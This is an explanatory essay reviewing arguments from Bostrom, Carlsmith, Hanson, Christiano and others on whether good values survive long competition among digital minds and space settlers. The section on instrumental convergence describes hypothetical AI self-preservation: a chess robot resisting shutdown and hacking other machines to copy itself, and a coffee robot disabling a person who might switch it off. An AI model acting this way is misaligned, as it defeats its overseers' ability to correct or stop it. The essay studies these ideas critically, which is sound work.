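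The signals that survive may have no value in themselves. Bostrom writes that a future signal could be like a nightingale's song or more like a toad's croak. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and an upload could similarly prove its wealth by running pointless calculations on expensive hardware.

He accepts that the signalling explanation is hard to rule out, but his objections are strong enough to show that we can't count on it. Even a successful signal might preserve only the behaviour. An upload that writes poems to impress employers doesn't need to like poetry, and it will stop writing them once an audit becomes a cheaper signal.

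### Whether consciousness is an expense

The outsourcing scenario assumes that uploads are conscious. Carlsmith argues that a digital mind could be conscious by imagining a person whose brain turns out to be a computer made of gold. If someone replaced the parts one by one with silver parts that did the same job, the person would behave exactly as before and still claim to be conscious. No step in the computation depends on which metal it runs on, so it would be odd if the person's consciousness did.

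Real brains complicate this argument, because they may depend on the exact properties of their materials. For example, it may be physically impossible to replace ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, without changing anything else. Another objection is that simulating a brain may not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. Carlsmith takes both points seriously but thinks the arguments for limiting consciousness to biology are much weaker than their supporters believe.

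If uploads are conscious, the next question is whether more efficient minds would be too. Carlsmith sees one reason to expect it. Consciousness may be closely tied to modelling oneself and keeping track of one's own internal states, and any capable agent probably needs to do that. On the other hand, evolution may have found only one of several solutions to the same problems. A species could fly without having feathers. Consciousness might also be a spandrel, a by-product with no function of its own. Each possibility has a different consequence under competition:

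| If consciousness is | Then competition would |
|---|---|
| part of any good self-model | keep it, because minds without it would work worse |
| one of several solutions to the same problems | keep it only where it is at least as cheap as the alternatives |
| a by-product that uses up resources | remove it |
| a by-product that costs nothing | neither keep nor remove it, so the next redesign might lose it by accident |

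Selection can remove parts that use resources but are no longer useful. Sotala cites cave fish, which lose their eyes over many generations in the dark, and an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put strands of viral RNA in a dish with everything they needed to copy themselves, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The strands no longer had to infect a cell or build a protein coat, and the shortest ones copied fastest. According to figures Sotala reports second-hand, the strands shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations.

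But Spiegelman's RNA lost so much because its environment had become extremely easy. Minds in a competitive economy would have to cope with clever rivals and unfamiliar problems, so they would still need most of their mental abilities. The experiment is evidence that selection removes what an environment no longer rewards, but it can't show whether consciousness is one of those things.

Outsourcing might also move consciousness elsewhere without ending it. If consciousness comes with self-modelling, an executive module that understands a client's goals and manages the client's life might be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious because its specialised processes share information widely. A large group of modules with fast connections might do the same, which would make it more like a brain than a company. Bostrom leaves open what such groups would be like, but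 says most of us would value them only if we thought they could have experiences.

Better neuroscience may not settle the question, because it is partly about what "consciousness" means. Carlsmith describes a view on which consciousness is like life. Once we know that a pattern in a computer program copies itself but has no metabolism, there is no further fact to discover about whether it is "really" alive. If consciousness is similar, there may be no further fact about whether Bostrom's society is uninhabited. People who knew how its parts work would still have to decide which of them to care about. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the most comfortable view for someone with a scientific picture of the world, but he can't bring himself to believe it, because his own consciousness seems to be more than a matter of classification.

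### What a fully competitive world might contain

Carlsmith expects even a world of extreme competition to contain a great deal of intelligence. He has called agents that value growth for its own sake "locust-like", a label he now regrets. He points out that real locusts don't plan ahead and that a cancer dies with its host, whereas an agent that wants to spread across the universe has to build very good spaceships and solve new problems. He therefore imagines minds with a godlike understanding of the world, though they might not be conscious. His interviewer adds that their machines would probably be complex and varied, unlike the uniform "grey goo" of science fiction. Carlsmith finds only limited comfort in a universe full of detailed machines.

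He is also unsure about other valuable things. If pleasure comes with getting what one wants, successful agents would feel some, but he thinks the case for this is harder to make than the case for consciousness. Competition might produce beauty, as selection did in the gazelle, but missiles are also built for performance and he doesn't find them especially beautiful. Constant adaptation might at least produce a changing variety of minds instead of endless copies of one design.

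Carlsmith doubts that such intelligent minds would work out what is good and then do it, even assuming that moral truths exist and that understanding them motivates people. If caring a little less about the good brings any advantage, enough selection will favour minds that care less, including some that know what they ought to do. But if competition ended before minds had stopped caring about the good, the winners could still act on it.

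Alexander agrees with Bostrom about the danger, but in his 2014 reply to *Superintelligence* he looks for hope in the patterns that competing agents might form. He imagines the last stage of the competition as a mass of tiny, very fast agents, each of which must make the most profitable move or die. To an outsider, their combined behaviour would look like matter following strange new laws. People have built patterns that copy themselves in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He suggests that patterns of economic activity might also copy themselves, then evolve and eventually become intelligent. No agent would have to give up any profit, because the patterns would consist of what the agents were already doing.

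Alexander warns at the top of the post that its second half is "total crackpottery". The idea that new minds could emerge this way isn't absurd, since life on Earth arose from chemistry that follows fixed laws. But they would need stable rules to build on, and the agents in Carlsmith's version of this world are too clever to provide them. Traders who notice a pattern in a market try to profit from it, which often makes the pattern disappear, and superintelligent agents would notice far more patterns. If new minds did appear, they would have their own drives, and there is no particular reason to expect those to resemble human ones. Alexander adds that the new minds might create a competitive economy themselves and fall into the same trap.

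## Two planners with different goals

In the earlier cases, minds lost ground because they spent time or money on things that didn't help them multiply. A patient mind could put those things off until the competition was over. We can test whether this would protect its values by comparing two planners that start with the same resources and are equally able and equally willing to wait. One is a utilitarian, which wants as much happiness as possible. The other is a paperclip maximiser, a stock example in this field, which wants as many paperclips as possible.

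It may be harder to build an AI system that aims at happiness than one that aims at something easy to measure, such as clicks on a website. The assumption that the two planners are equally able sets this difficulty aside. Carlsmith treats it as a separate problem and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if engineers had solved it.

### Machines that never evolved

Perhaps neither planner would compete unless someone built it to. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without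 clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Bostrom agrees with their starting point. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its reputation, but an AI system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He disagrees with them about what such a system would do to reach its goal.

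*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an influential paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, uses a chess robot as the example. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

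These are instrumental drives, so the robot would not resist being switched off if that led to more chess. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people have good reasons to. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

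### The coffee robot

Zador and LeCun's article led to an argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person will switch the robot off on the way with probability $p$, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small $p$ is.

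Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun thought nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Both replies can go into the model. If $k$ is the expected loss from retaliation and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the designer sets for harming people, the robot presses the button only if

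$$p > k + \lambda$$

So a robot with a large enough penalty would leave the person alone. But the designer has to set a suitable penalty for everything the robot might damage, and Russell doubted that anyone could list it all in advance. As an example of clever people giving a powerful system a bad objective, he pointed to Facebook, which had once chosen posts to maximise clicks. LeCun had mentioned that the company later gave this up, which he took as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Both are right about what happened, but Facebook's software could not resist the correction, whereas a more capable planner would have a reason to resist if Omohundro is right.

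LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans, which live mostly alone, would try to dominate each other. This is weak evidence about the two planners, because an orangutan may have little to gain from ruling others and can't plan a thousand years ahead.

His best reply was that the robot no longer needs to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. An agent with a limited task has no reason to keep gathering resources, so it wouldn't take part in a long competition. But this doesn't help if anyone also builds agents with unlimited goals. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, thought safe objectives might be possible, but he asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed.

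### What the convergence argument needs

The argument works only if the agent's goal extends some way into the future and the agent is more likely to achieve it by surviving. Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping the same goal could be more basic than staying alive, because another copy can carry on the work.

The goal must also be about the world outside the planner. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to maximise the number in its internal record of wins. It could change the number and never play again. A paperclip maximiser with this flaw would need to control its counter, and perhaps defend it, but it would not need steel to make paperclips.

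Competition might lead even a patient, rational planner with a well-defined goal to change that goal. Omohundro credits Shulman with the example of an agent that starts to value revenge for its own sake and shows this to its rivals, who leave it alone because they know it will retaliate even when doing so harms it. Bostrom adds that an agent might make honouring its agreements a final goal so that others will trust it.

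More resources must also help the planner achieve its goal. A planner that wants one good poem needs far fewer than one that wants to fill the universe with poems. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that the argument predicts which intermediate goals agents will pursue but not the particular actions they will take. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser meet all these conditions, so both have reason to survive, keep their goals and gather resources. These conclusions rest on argument and a toy model, and they describe what would be rational for a planner with a given goal. Whether real systems become such planners is an empirical question.

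### Copying a rival's strategy

If both planners need the same things, the utilitarian can do whatever the paperclip maximiser does and build something different at the end. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) frames this idea in terms of "flexible influence", or power that can later be used for many purposes. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible influence.

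The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be second and use that strategy. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so the first player would also always win. Both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no such strategy.

For the two planners, a simple version goes as follows. Let $R(s)$ be the resources that strategy $s$ leaves a planner with on some distant date. The utilitarian can turn each unit into an amount $a$ of happiness, and the paperclip maximiser can turn it into $b$ paperclips. They want to maximise

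$$U_{\text{happiness}} = a\,R(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_{\text{paperclips}} = b\,R(s)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ do not affect which strategy is best. Both planners choose the one with the largest $R(s)$, so if they start equal, they finish equal. In the Price equation, the covariance between an agent's goal and its success is zero. Competition could still remove careless or impatient agents, but it would no longer select among the values of patient ones.

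Patience matters a great deal. If the utilitarian spent just 1% of its wealth on happiness each year, while the paperclip maximiser saved everything and earned the same return, the utilitarian would fall behind much as the sociable minds did in the one-point example. After 460 years it would hold about 1% of the two planners' combined wealth.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of tripling a planner's resources and a 40% chance of losing them all. A planner that values resources in proportion to their quantity would accept, because on average it ends up with 1.8 times as much. One that regards three times the resources as only one and a half times as good would refuse. If a thousand planners of the first kind each made ten such bets, only about six would be likely to have anything left. But each of the six would own 59,049 times its original stake, and together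 they would have far more than a thousand cautious planners who never bet. The utilitarian would bet like the paperclip maximiser, but many people would not, because they care more about securing a good future than about making it as large as possible.

### How much people would have to plan

The proof about noughts and crosses is also a limited guide to real competition because it shows what follows if a winning strategy exists, without requiring anyone to find it. A group of humans would have to find their strategy and carry it out. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people may fail to understand a complex strategy and so be unable to copy it. An AI assistant could plan for them, but if it respected their mistaken wishes, it would do worse than a rival that corrected every mistake.

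Christiano replied that the assistant wouldn't need detailed instructions. People could ask it to gain influence that they could use later and to keep them in control. Such an assistant would know as much about useful resources as its rivals do. This answers part of the objection, but only if people can trust an assistant whose plans they don't understand. Dai thought Christiano used a narrow idea of people's wishes to argue that the assistant would be safe, and a much broader one to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano said he meant what people would want after reflection.

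They also disagreed about people who don't care much about the distant future. Christiano argued that such people give rival AI systems only a one-time advantage. Suppose humans own half of all resources, and three quarters of that half belongs to people who spend it on the present. The remaining humans then hold a fifth of the resources devoted to the future, and they keep that fifth if they can copy their rivals' strategies. Dai answered that even one such loss could waste much of the universe's potential value. Christiano worried about people who hand their resources to an AI system with bad goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

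So even if the assumption is true, it doesn't guarantee a good future. It concerns how much influence people can get, but the outcome also depends on how many of them compete for the long term and what they do with their influence.

### Whether values and competition come apart

Over a very long competition, a planner also has to make sure its successors share its goal. Perfect copies would share it, but a planner that only copies itself will fall behind rivals that design better minds. Each new design might want something slightly different, and checking for such differences uses resources. An agent that is happy for its successors to flourish, whatever their goals, can skip the checks.

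Suppose a careful planner checks every successor. This costs it 2% of its resources each generation and prevents all drift. A careless planner of the same starting size skips the checks, so in each generation some of the resources that served its original goal pass to successors with new goals. The lineages grow equally fast in other respects, and nobody returns to an old goal. After 100 generations, they divide the total as follows:

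| Share of all resources held by | 1% drift per generation | 5% drift per generation |
|---|---|---|
| The careful planner's goal | 12% | 12% |
| The careless planner's original goal | 32% | 0.5% |
| New goals in the careless lineage | 56% | 88% |

If drift is slow, careful checking isn't worthwhile even for a planner that cares only about its original goal. If drift is fast, the checks protect the goal, but the careless lineage still takes most of the resources. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser face this problem equally, because both have fixed goals and could lose to agents that don't mind what their successors want.

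Advanced minds might avoid the problem. Software doesn't age or die, and its makers can inspect it, so values might last much longer than they do in human societies. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to write down their goals and protect them, which would let a planner redesign everything else and leave the goal alone. But preserving a written goal doesn't ensure that the redesigned system will pursue it, and today's trained systems don't have a separate part that contains their goals.

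The orthogonality thesis also seems to help, since it implies that a highly capable mind with any given goal is possible. However, Bostrom notes that this doesn't make such a mind easy to build. If some goals are easier to pass on to successors, they could become more common.

Omohundro also argues that competition makes agents more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, wasting money on every trip. Rivals can exploit such preferences, so capable agents have a reason to remove them. But this pressure doesn't favour a fixed goal over a loose one, because an agent that wants as many successors as possible, of any kind, is also consistent.

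Historical evidence on controlling successors is mixed. Britain lost its American colonies, but their success spread its language and legal traditions much further than a smaller, more obedient empire might have. The authoritarian governments that most tightly control what their citizens say and believe haven't become the most powerful. These examples suggest that strict control of successors has disadvantages, but they don't show how large those would be for software, since no government has been able to inspect a citizen's mind or restore it from a backup.

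The best amount of checking probably depends on the environment. Where many resources are unclaimed, the agents that expand quickly gain most, and an unfamiliar kind of mind is also harder to check. Agents gain less from haste in a crowded world with few new designs. A single world power might end competition between states, but its own parts could still compete for influence. Values and competition could stay connected even without constant open conflict.

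If they do, an AI system that plans to compete first and serve human values later would struggle to keep that purpose through a very long series of redesigns. A paperclip maximiser would have the same problem, which makes a universe full of paperclips less likely. People could still influence the result by choosing which minds come first. Living things have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still carry many traits from distant ancestors, so a first generation of minds that people would be glad to see flourish might pass on some of what they value. Passing values on this way would be less secure than giving the minds a fixed goal, if a fixed goal could be made to last.

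### Strategies that good agents can't copy

Carlsmith lists indifference to drift among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He worries most about expansion-only agents, which want growth for its own sake and would matter most in a race to settle space. His other examples depend on what good agents refuse to do, what they have to protect, and how they think and persuade.

A moral constraint is the simplest case. If the paperclip maximiser wins a contract with a promise it intends to break, an agent that won't lie can't use the same tactic. But honesty can be an advantage if partners can inspect each other's goals, because they will prefer an agent that values keeping its word for its own sake. The paperclip maximiser would then have a reason to adopt the same constraint, as in Bostrom's example, and competition would spread honesty instead of removing it. If nobody can inspect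 anyone's goals, lying is an advantage until the liar becomes known for it.

A strict utilitarian doesn't have this problem, because it would lie whenever lying led to more happiness. Carlsmith points out that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a tradition that judges actions by their consequences, so the utilitarian is an easy test for it. Most people's values include promises, rights and special duties to others, which are harder to set aside for a few thousand years.

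Harmful strategies are a problem even for the utilitarian. Suppose the most productive method relies on conscious workers who suffer. It yields 200 units of resources, compared with 100 for a kinder method, but the suffering cancels out the happiness from 150 units. The utilitarian would choose the kinder method, which produces a net 100 units' worth of happiness rather than 50, and would end up with a third of the total resources while its rival used the harmful method. If the suffering cancelled out only 50 units, the utilitarian would copy its rival and keep its half, but the future would contain less happiness than the same resources could support without the suffering.

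It is also possible that the most productive methods are kind. The success of liberal societies over the past hundred years gives this some support. Carlsmith thinks a century is far too short to show which of all possible political systems is the most competitive, and most of them have never been tried.

If the utilitarian's makers want it to protect biological humans, it has to provide them with air, food and safety, while the paperclip maximiser can move its factories to wherever energy is cheap. The cost of keeping people alive might become trivial as the economy grows. The larger danger is that a rival could threaten to kill them, since a dead person is much harder to replace than a factory. An agent whose only goal was to preserve one ancient statue would be just as easy to threaten, so this weakness isn't specific to good values.

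Persuasion might favour good values, because it should be easier to recruit people to a project that promises happiness than to one that promises paperclips. But the paperclip maximiser could copy this strategy and falsely promise happiness too. Values might also spread because they flatter or frighten people, which has little to do with whether the values are good.

Finally, an agent that reflects less may act sooner. One company might stop to consider whether its new digital workers can suffer, while another never asks and takes the market. If the answer would have horrified the second company, it made a mistake by its own standards but still won the market. Reflection can also help an agent compete by revealing a bad investment or a trap. It is a disadvantage mainly when the first to act keeps what it takes, or when others bear the consequences of its mistakes.

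Carlsmith admits that his list makes failure look easy, because he can choose whichever rival has the right advantage. A bad agent might also have moral constraints, frail dependants or a habit of long reflection. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but the utilitarian only has to compete with the rivals that people or other minds actually create, and these may never include the most dangerous ones.

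## A race to settle space

An expansion-only agent has its best chance where resources belong to whoever arrives first, and space beyond the solar system may be like that. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economics to model how settlers would behave there after a very long time. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but the model applies equally to minds that leave Earth. The argument is mathematical, and nobody has observed the process it describes.

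### Hanson's model of the frontier

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable matter around it. The seed grows into a colony, which builds more seeds and launches them towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, since settlers may travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The first seed to land therefore keeps the oasis. He also assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony acts on its own values, and that selection has had time to determine who is at the frontier.

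A colony can spend its resources on more seeds, faster seeds, or seeds with better protection against dust and cosmic rays. The number of surviving seeds it delivers to the next region is

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C \cdot A}$$

Here $R(s)$ is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds after $s$ years of growth. Each seed uses an amount $C$, and the colony has to launch $A$ seeds for one to survive the flight. If the seeds fly a distance $x$ at speed $v$, a generation takes $T = s + x/v$ years, and the settlers advance at an average speed of $x/T$.

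Suppose that $G$ is greater than 1 at the frontier. Some colonies could then launch a little sooner, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until the settlers in front are the ones who solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1$$

At that point $G$ equals 1. However many seeds a colony launches, on average only one survives to found another colony.

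Suppose each flight covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Building a seed takes one unit of resources, and one seed in a hundred survives. A colony starts with one unit and doubles its resources every 10 years. If it waits 100 years, it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which about ten survive. If it launches as soon as it has enough resources for 100 seeds, it waits only 66 years, and its lineage advances at 11.6% of the speed of light instead of 8.3%.

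Colonies that spend part of their resources on anything else, such as happy lives for their members, need longer to save up for 100 seeds:

| Share spent on other things | Years per generation | Speed of advance (share of light speed) | Distance behind after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.4 | 11.57% | 0 |
| 1% | 86.6 | 11.55% | about 190 light-years |
| 10% | 88.0 | 11.37% | about 2,000 light-years |
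| 50% | 96.4 | 10.37% | about 12,000 light-years |
| 90% | 119.7 | 8.36% | about 32,000 light-years |

Because growth is exponential, a colony that devotes 90% of its resources to things other than spreading is only 28% slower. But settlers who fall slightly behind eventually find every oasis they reach already taken. The frontier therefore selects for those who devote almost everything to spreading.

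In the full model, colonists also choose how far and how fast their seeds fly and how well to protect them. Protection can be worth enormous resources. If one seed in a trillion would survive a flight, halving the rate at which seeds are lost along the way raises survival to one in a million, and halving that rate again raises survival to one in a thousand.

Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up, so they don't stay to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much starlight and stellar matter might remain, because exploiting it takes too long for colonists in a hurry. A slower wave of settlers with other values could use what is left. Hanson doesn't analyse such waves in detail,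 but he notes that one moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half as much volume.

Selection also needs many generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in flights of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, more than twenty times as many as the work-only minds needed to reach half the population in the one-point example. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with settlement over long distances, which involves few generations. If probes fly straight from one galaxy to the next, selection has fewer generations in which to change the first settlers' values.

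### Waste that both sides regret

Suppose the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser each settle 50 galaxies. If they race, each burns 60% of its matter for speed and keeps the equivalent of 20 galaxies. If they agree to travel more slowly and burn only 10%, each keeps the equivalent of 45. Carlsmith calls such a race a negative-sum dynamic because it leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. The race is wasteful, but it doesn't put good values at a disadvantage, since the utilitarian has half of what remains in either case. Both sides would welcome an agreement.

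They might still fail to enforce one. In an email to Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson considered "sooners", settlers who slip ahead of an agreed pace. The resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. This is because settlers in the model only just replace themselves at the fastest sustainable speed. Pursuers have to go faster, so their numbers shrink on every flight. If they halve each time, a chase of ten flights needs 1,024 pursuers at the start for one to arrive, and a chase of twenty needs about a million.

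Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. He also suggested that if regions cooperated internally, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders, and their interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

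### An agent that prefers the race

Even perfect enforcement wouldn't help if one side doesn't want an agreement. Carlsmith imagines an expansion-only agent that arrives in a galaxy and burns it to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maximiser would rather avoid this because it wants the matter for paperclips. The expansion-only agent has no other use for the matter, so it gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. If it enjoys building weapons, it would also refuse to limit an arms race.

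This is a disadvantage for good values and a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. The utilitarian can burn its galaxies too, but then it has little left to turn into happiness. If it saves them, it reaches fewer. An ordinary rival might agree to hold back if the utilitarian did the same, but an expansion-only agent would take the lead.

The problem can arise even if nobody builds such an agent in its pure form. In reply to a question, Carlsmith said he expects a gradient, in which agents that value growth for its own sake slightly more gain slightly more. He is less worried about meeting aliens that value only expansion, because he suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach. In that case, the dangerous rivals would come from Earth.

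### How much a small lead is worth

Even a tiny difference in speed matters if the race is long enough. Suppose two agents start 10 light-years apart at the same time and expand steadily in all directions, and that their seeds can fly past each other's settlements. The region that the slower agent reaches first is a sphere with radius

$$r = \frac{k\,d}{1-k^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between their starting points and $k$ is the slower agent's speed divided by the faster one's. For a small fractional difference $\varepsilon$ in speed, this is about $d/(2\varepsilon)$. A 1% disadvantage limits the slower agent to a sphere with a radius of about 500 light-years, a small part of one galaxy.

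Nothing can travel faster than light, so an agent that travels close to that speed can't fall far behind a rival. In the table, the rival advances at almost exactly the speed of light. The energy column gives the kinetic energy of each kilogram as a multiple of the energy contained in its mass.

| Slower agent's speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram | Rival's largest possible lead | Radius of the slower agent's sphere |
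|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 11% | 47 light-years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1% | 500 light-years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 0.1% | 5,000 light-years |
| 99.9999% | 706 | one in a million | 5 million light-years |

The speed limit therefore reduces the advantage without removing it. The expansion of the universe may reduce it more. Galaxies beyond some billions of light-years recede too quickly for anyone ever to reach them. If that distance is 10 billion light-years, a lead of one part in a billion would leave the slower agent about an eighth of the reachable volume, and a lead of one part in ten billion would leave it nearly half.

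These figures describe the average speed of advance, which includes stops. In the worked example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, but the settlers advance at less than an eighth of it. Burning resources could help by shortening the stops as well as the flights. But a faster seed hits dust harder, and beyond some unknown speed, dust might destroy so many seeds that the expansion-only agent would gain nothing by burning more.

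### Spending late and starting late

Carl Shulman has argued that a patient altruist would lose almost nothing in such a race if it expanded as fast as its rival until no unclaimed galaxies remained within reach. Its probes would need only one extra instruction, to turn resources into happy lives at the end. Because the probes already need huge stores of astronomical and technical data, he estimates that the instruction might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the altruist would be a hundredth of a light-year behind its rival. If the two started 10 light-years apart, the altruist's sphere would have a radius of 5 trillion light-years, far more than anyone can reach.

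This removes the disadvantage of having a different goal, but the altruist must still burn matter for as long as burning makes its rival faster. Shulman answers that burning becomes less useful as space fills up, and that nobody needs to burn the last oases to reach somewhere else. Those last oases could be a large share of the total, because the outer fifth of a sphere's radius contains about half its volume. Even if both agents burned everything closer in, the altruist could keep whatever it had settled in that outer half.

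The plan also depends on the altruist's goal staying the same for billions of years, and copying a ruthless strategy could create suffering along the way. At Hanson's frontier, nearly every seed may die in flight, which would matter a great deal if the seeds were conscious. A probe would probably be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for a mind, but the computers that run a colony could be larger.

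Delaying departure is much more dangerous than delaying spending. If two agents can send seeds from the same solar system at the same speed, and one first spends a century deciding what it values, the other will arrive first wherever it has sent seeds. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk described such a race to launch probes as a serious way for reflective agents to lose. In the cases Hanson could solve in his model, however, competitive settlers don't leave in earnest until growth at home starts to slow, because their resources multiply faster there before that point. An agent could reflect until then without falling behind.

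### Defending a settled galaxy

The altruist can stop racing and start using its resources for other things only if it can defend the space it has settled. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart, and have invented everything useful. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more matter and energy than the defender, but warns that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details.

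Rob Wiblin, presenting this analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers three kinds of weapon. A laser beam gives no warning, but the attacker aims it using information that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star or planet on a predictable path, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random. A projectile can steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it gives the defender up to a quarter of a million years of warning, and a small push from a defensive laser makes it miss. An invasion fleet has to brake for thousands of years in full view, then fight an enemy whose industry is all nearby.

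*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned critique, objects that the laser beam would spread to millions of kilometres wide over such a distance. That would be true of a planet-sized array, but one as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun could in principle focus infrared light on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. A wider beam would weaken the attacker, so the objection doesn't undermine Millidge's conclusion. But at the power Wiblin gives, 10³⁵ watts, even a beam a few million kilometres wide could still blow Earth apart within minutes.

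It is less clear that defence would require few resources during the settlement race. A projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light from a star 10 light-years away gives about thirteen months of warning, and a new colony has few sensors or lasers. Millidge accepts that a young civilisation could be highly vulnerable to a first strike. Wiblin also says that scattered, moving habitats, which a defender may need, use energy somewhat less efficiently than fixed structures around stars.

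The attacker's goal also matters. Millidge makes an exception for attackers who hate the other side enough to accept a loss. An expansion-only agent that wants to own as much as possible would avoid a war in which it would lose more than it gained, but an agent that values burning resources for its own sake would not have that reason to avoid one.

Speed would also matter more if defence took few resources. If whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it, the final division of galaxies depends almost entirely on the settlement phase, which Wiblin expects to last a few million years. The expansion-only agent's galaxies would then be as safe as everyone else's.

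A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in most respects, so leaving expansion-only agents unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that distant resources are hard to reach in time, so whoever gets there first can protect them with a small fraction of what they contain. But the commenter also noted that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge.

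The 20% figure assumes that expansion-only agents destroy everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. If they also took a tenth of all resources by arriving first when defenders have the advantage, the expected loss would be 28%. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, but he is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence wins in space. He still thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on such agents.

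The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. In the LessWrong discussion, the same commenter put the chance that an advanced agent could trigger it at around 40%, based on conversations with better-informed people. Vacuum decay didn't count against the defender's advantage as the commenter defined it, because it wouldn't win anyone territory, but it could let an agent with few resources destroy everyone else's resources.

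### What physics would have to show

A patient altruist would keep most of its share if burning more matter soon stopped adding speed. For agents that start 10 light-years apart, the remaining gain in speed would have to be below roughly one part in ten billion. The threshold is lower for agents that leave from the same solar system, because it is proportional to the distance between their starting points. Much depends on how badly dust damages objects moving at nearly light speed, and on whether probes can travel between galaxies without stopping.

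Defence would have to work between neighbouring stars as well as between galaxies, and early enough to protect a colony that has just landed. Finally, it would have to be impossible for any agent to trigger vacuum decay, or anything like it, because neither speed nor strong defences would protect a galaxy from that.

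## Societies of AIs that need to cooperate

Most minds in a long competition would meet the same neighbours repeatedly, so friendship and similar drives could be an advantage if they help a mind deal with its neighbours better than its rivals do. This would not apply to a probe flying between galaxies, which has nobody to trade with.

### Values traded away

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argues that under harsh enough competition, agents trade away every value that doesn't help them survive and reproduce, and those that refuse die out. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch seems to stand for a civilisation that everyone hates and nobody controls.

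One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each earns $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's profit by $1, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and once every farm has one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He earns $999 and the others earn $699, so they start to copy him. By the time 400 farms have disconnected, Steve is down to $600, less than he earned when everyone used a filter. All the farmers except one, Mike, then sign a pact to use filters, but Mike earns more than the others, so they start to disconnect their filters again.

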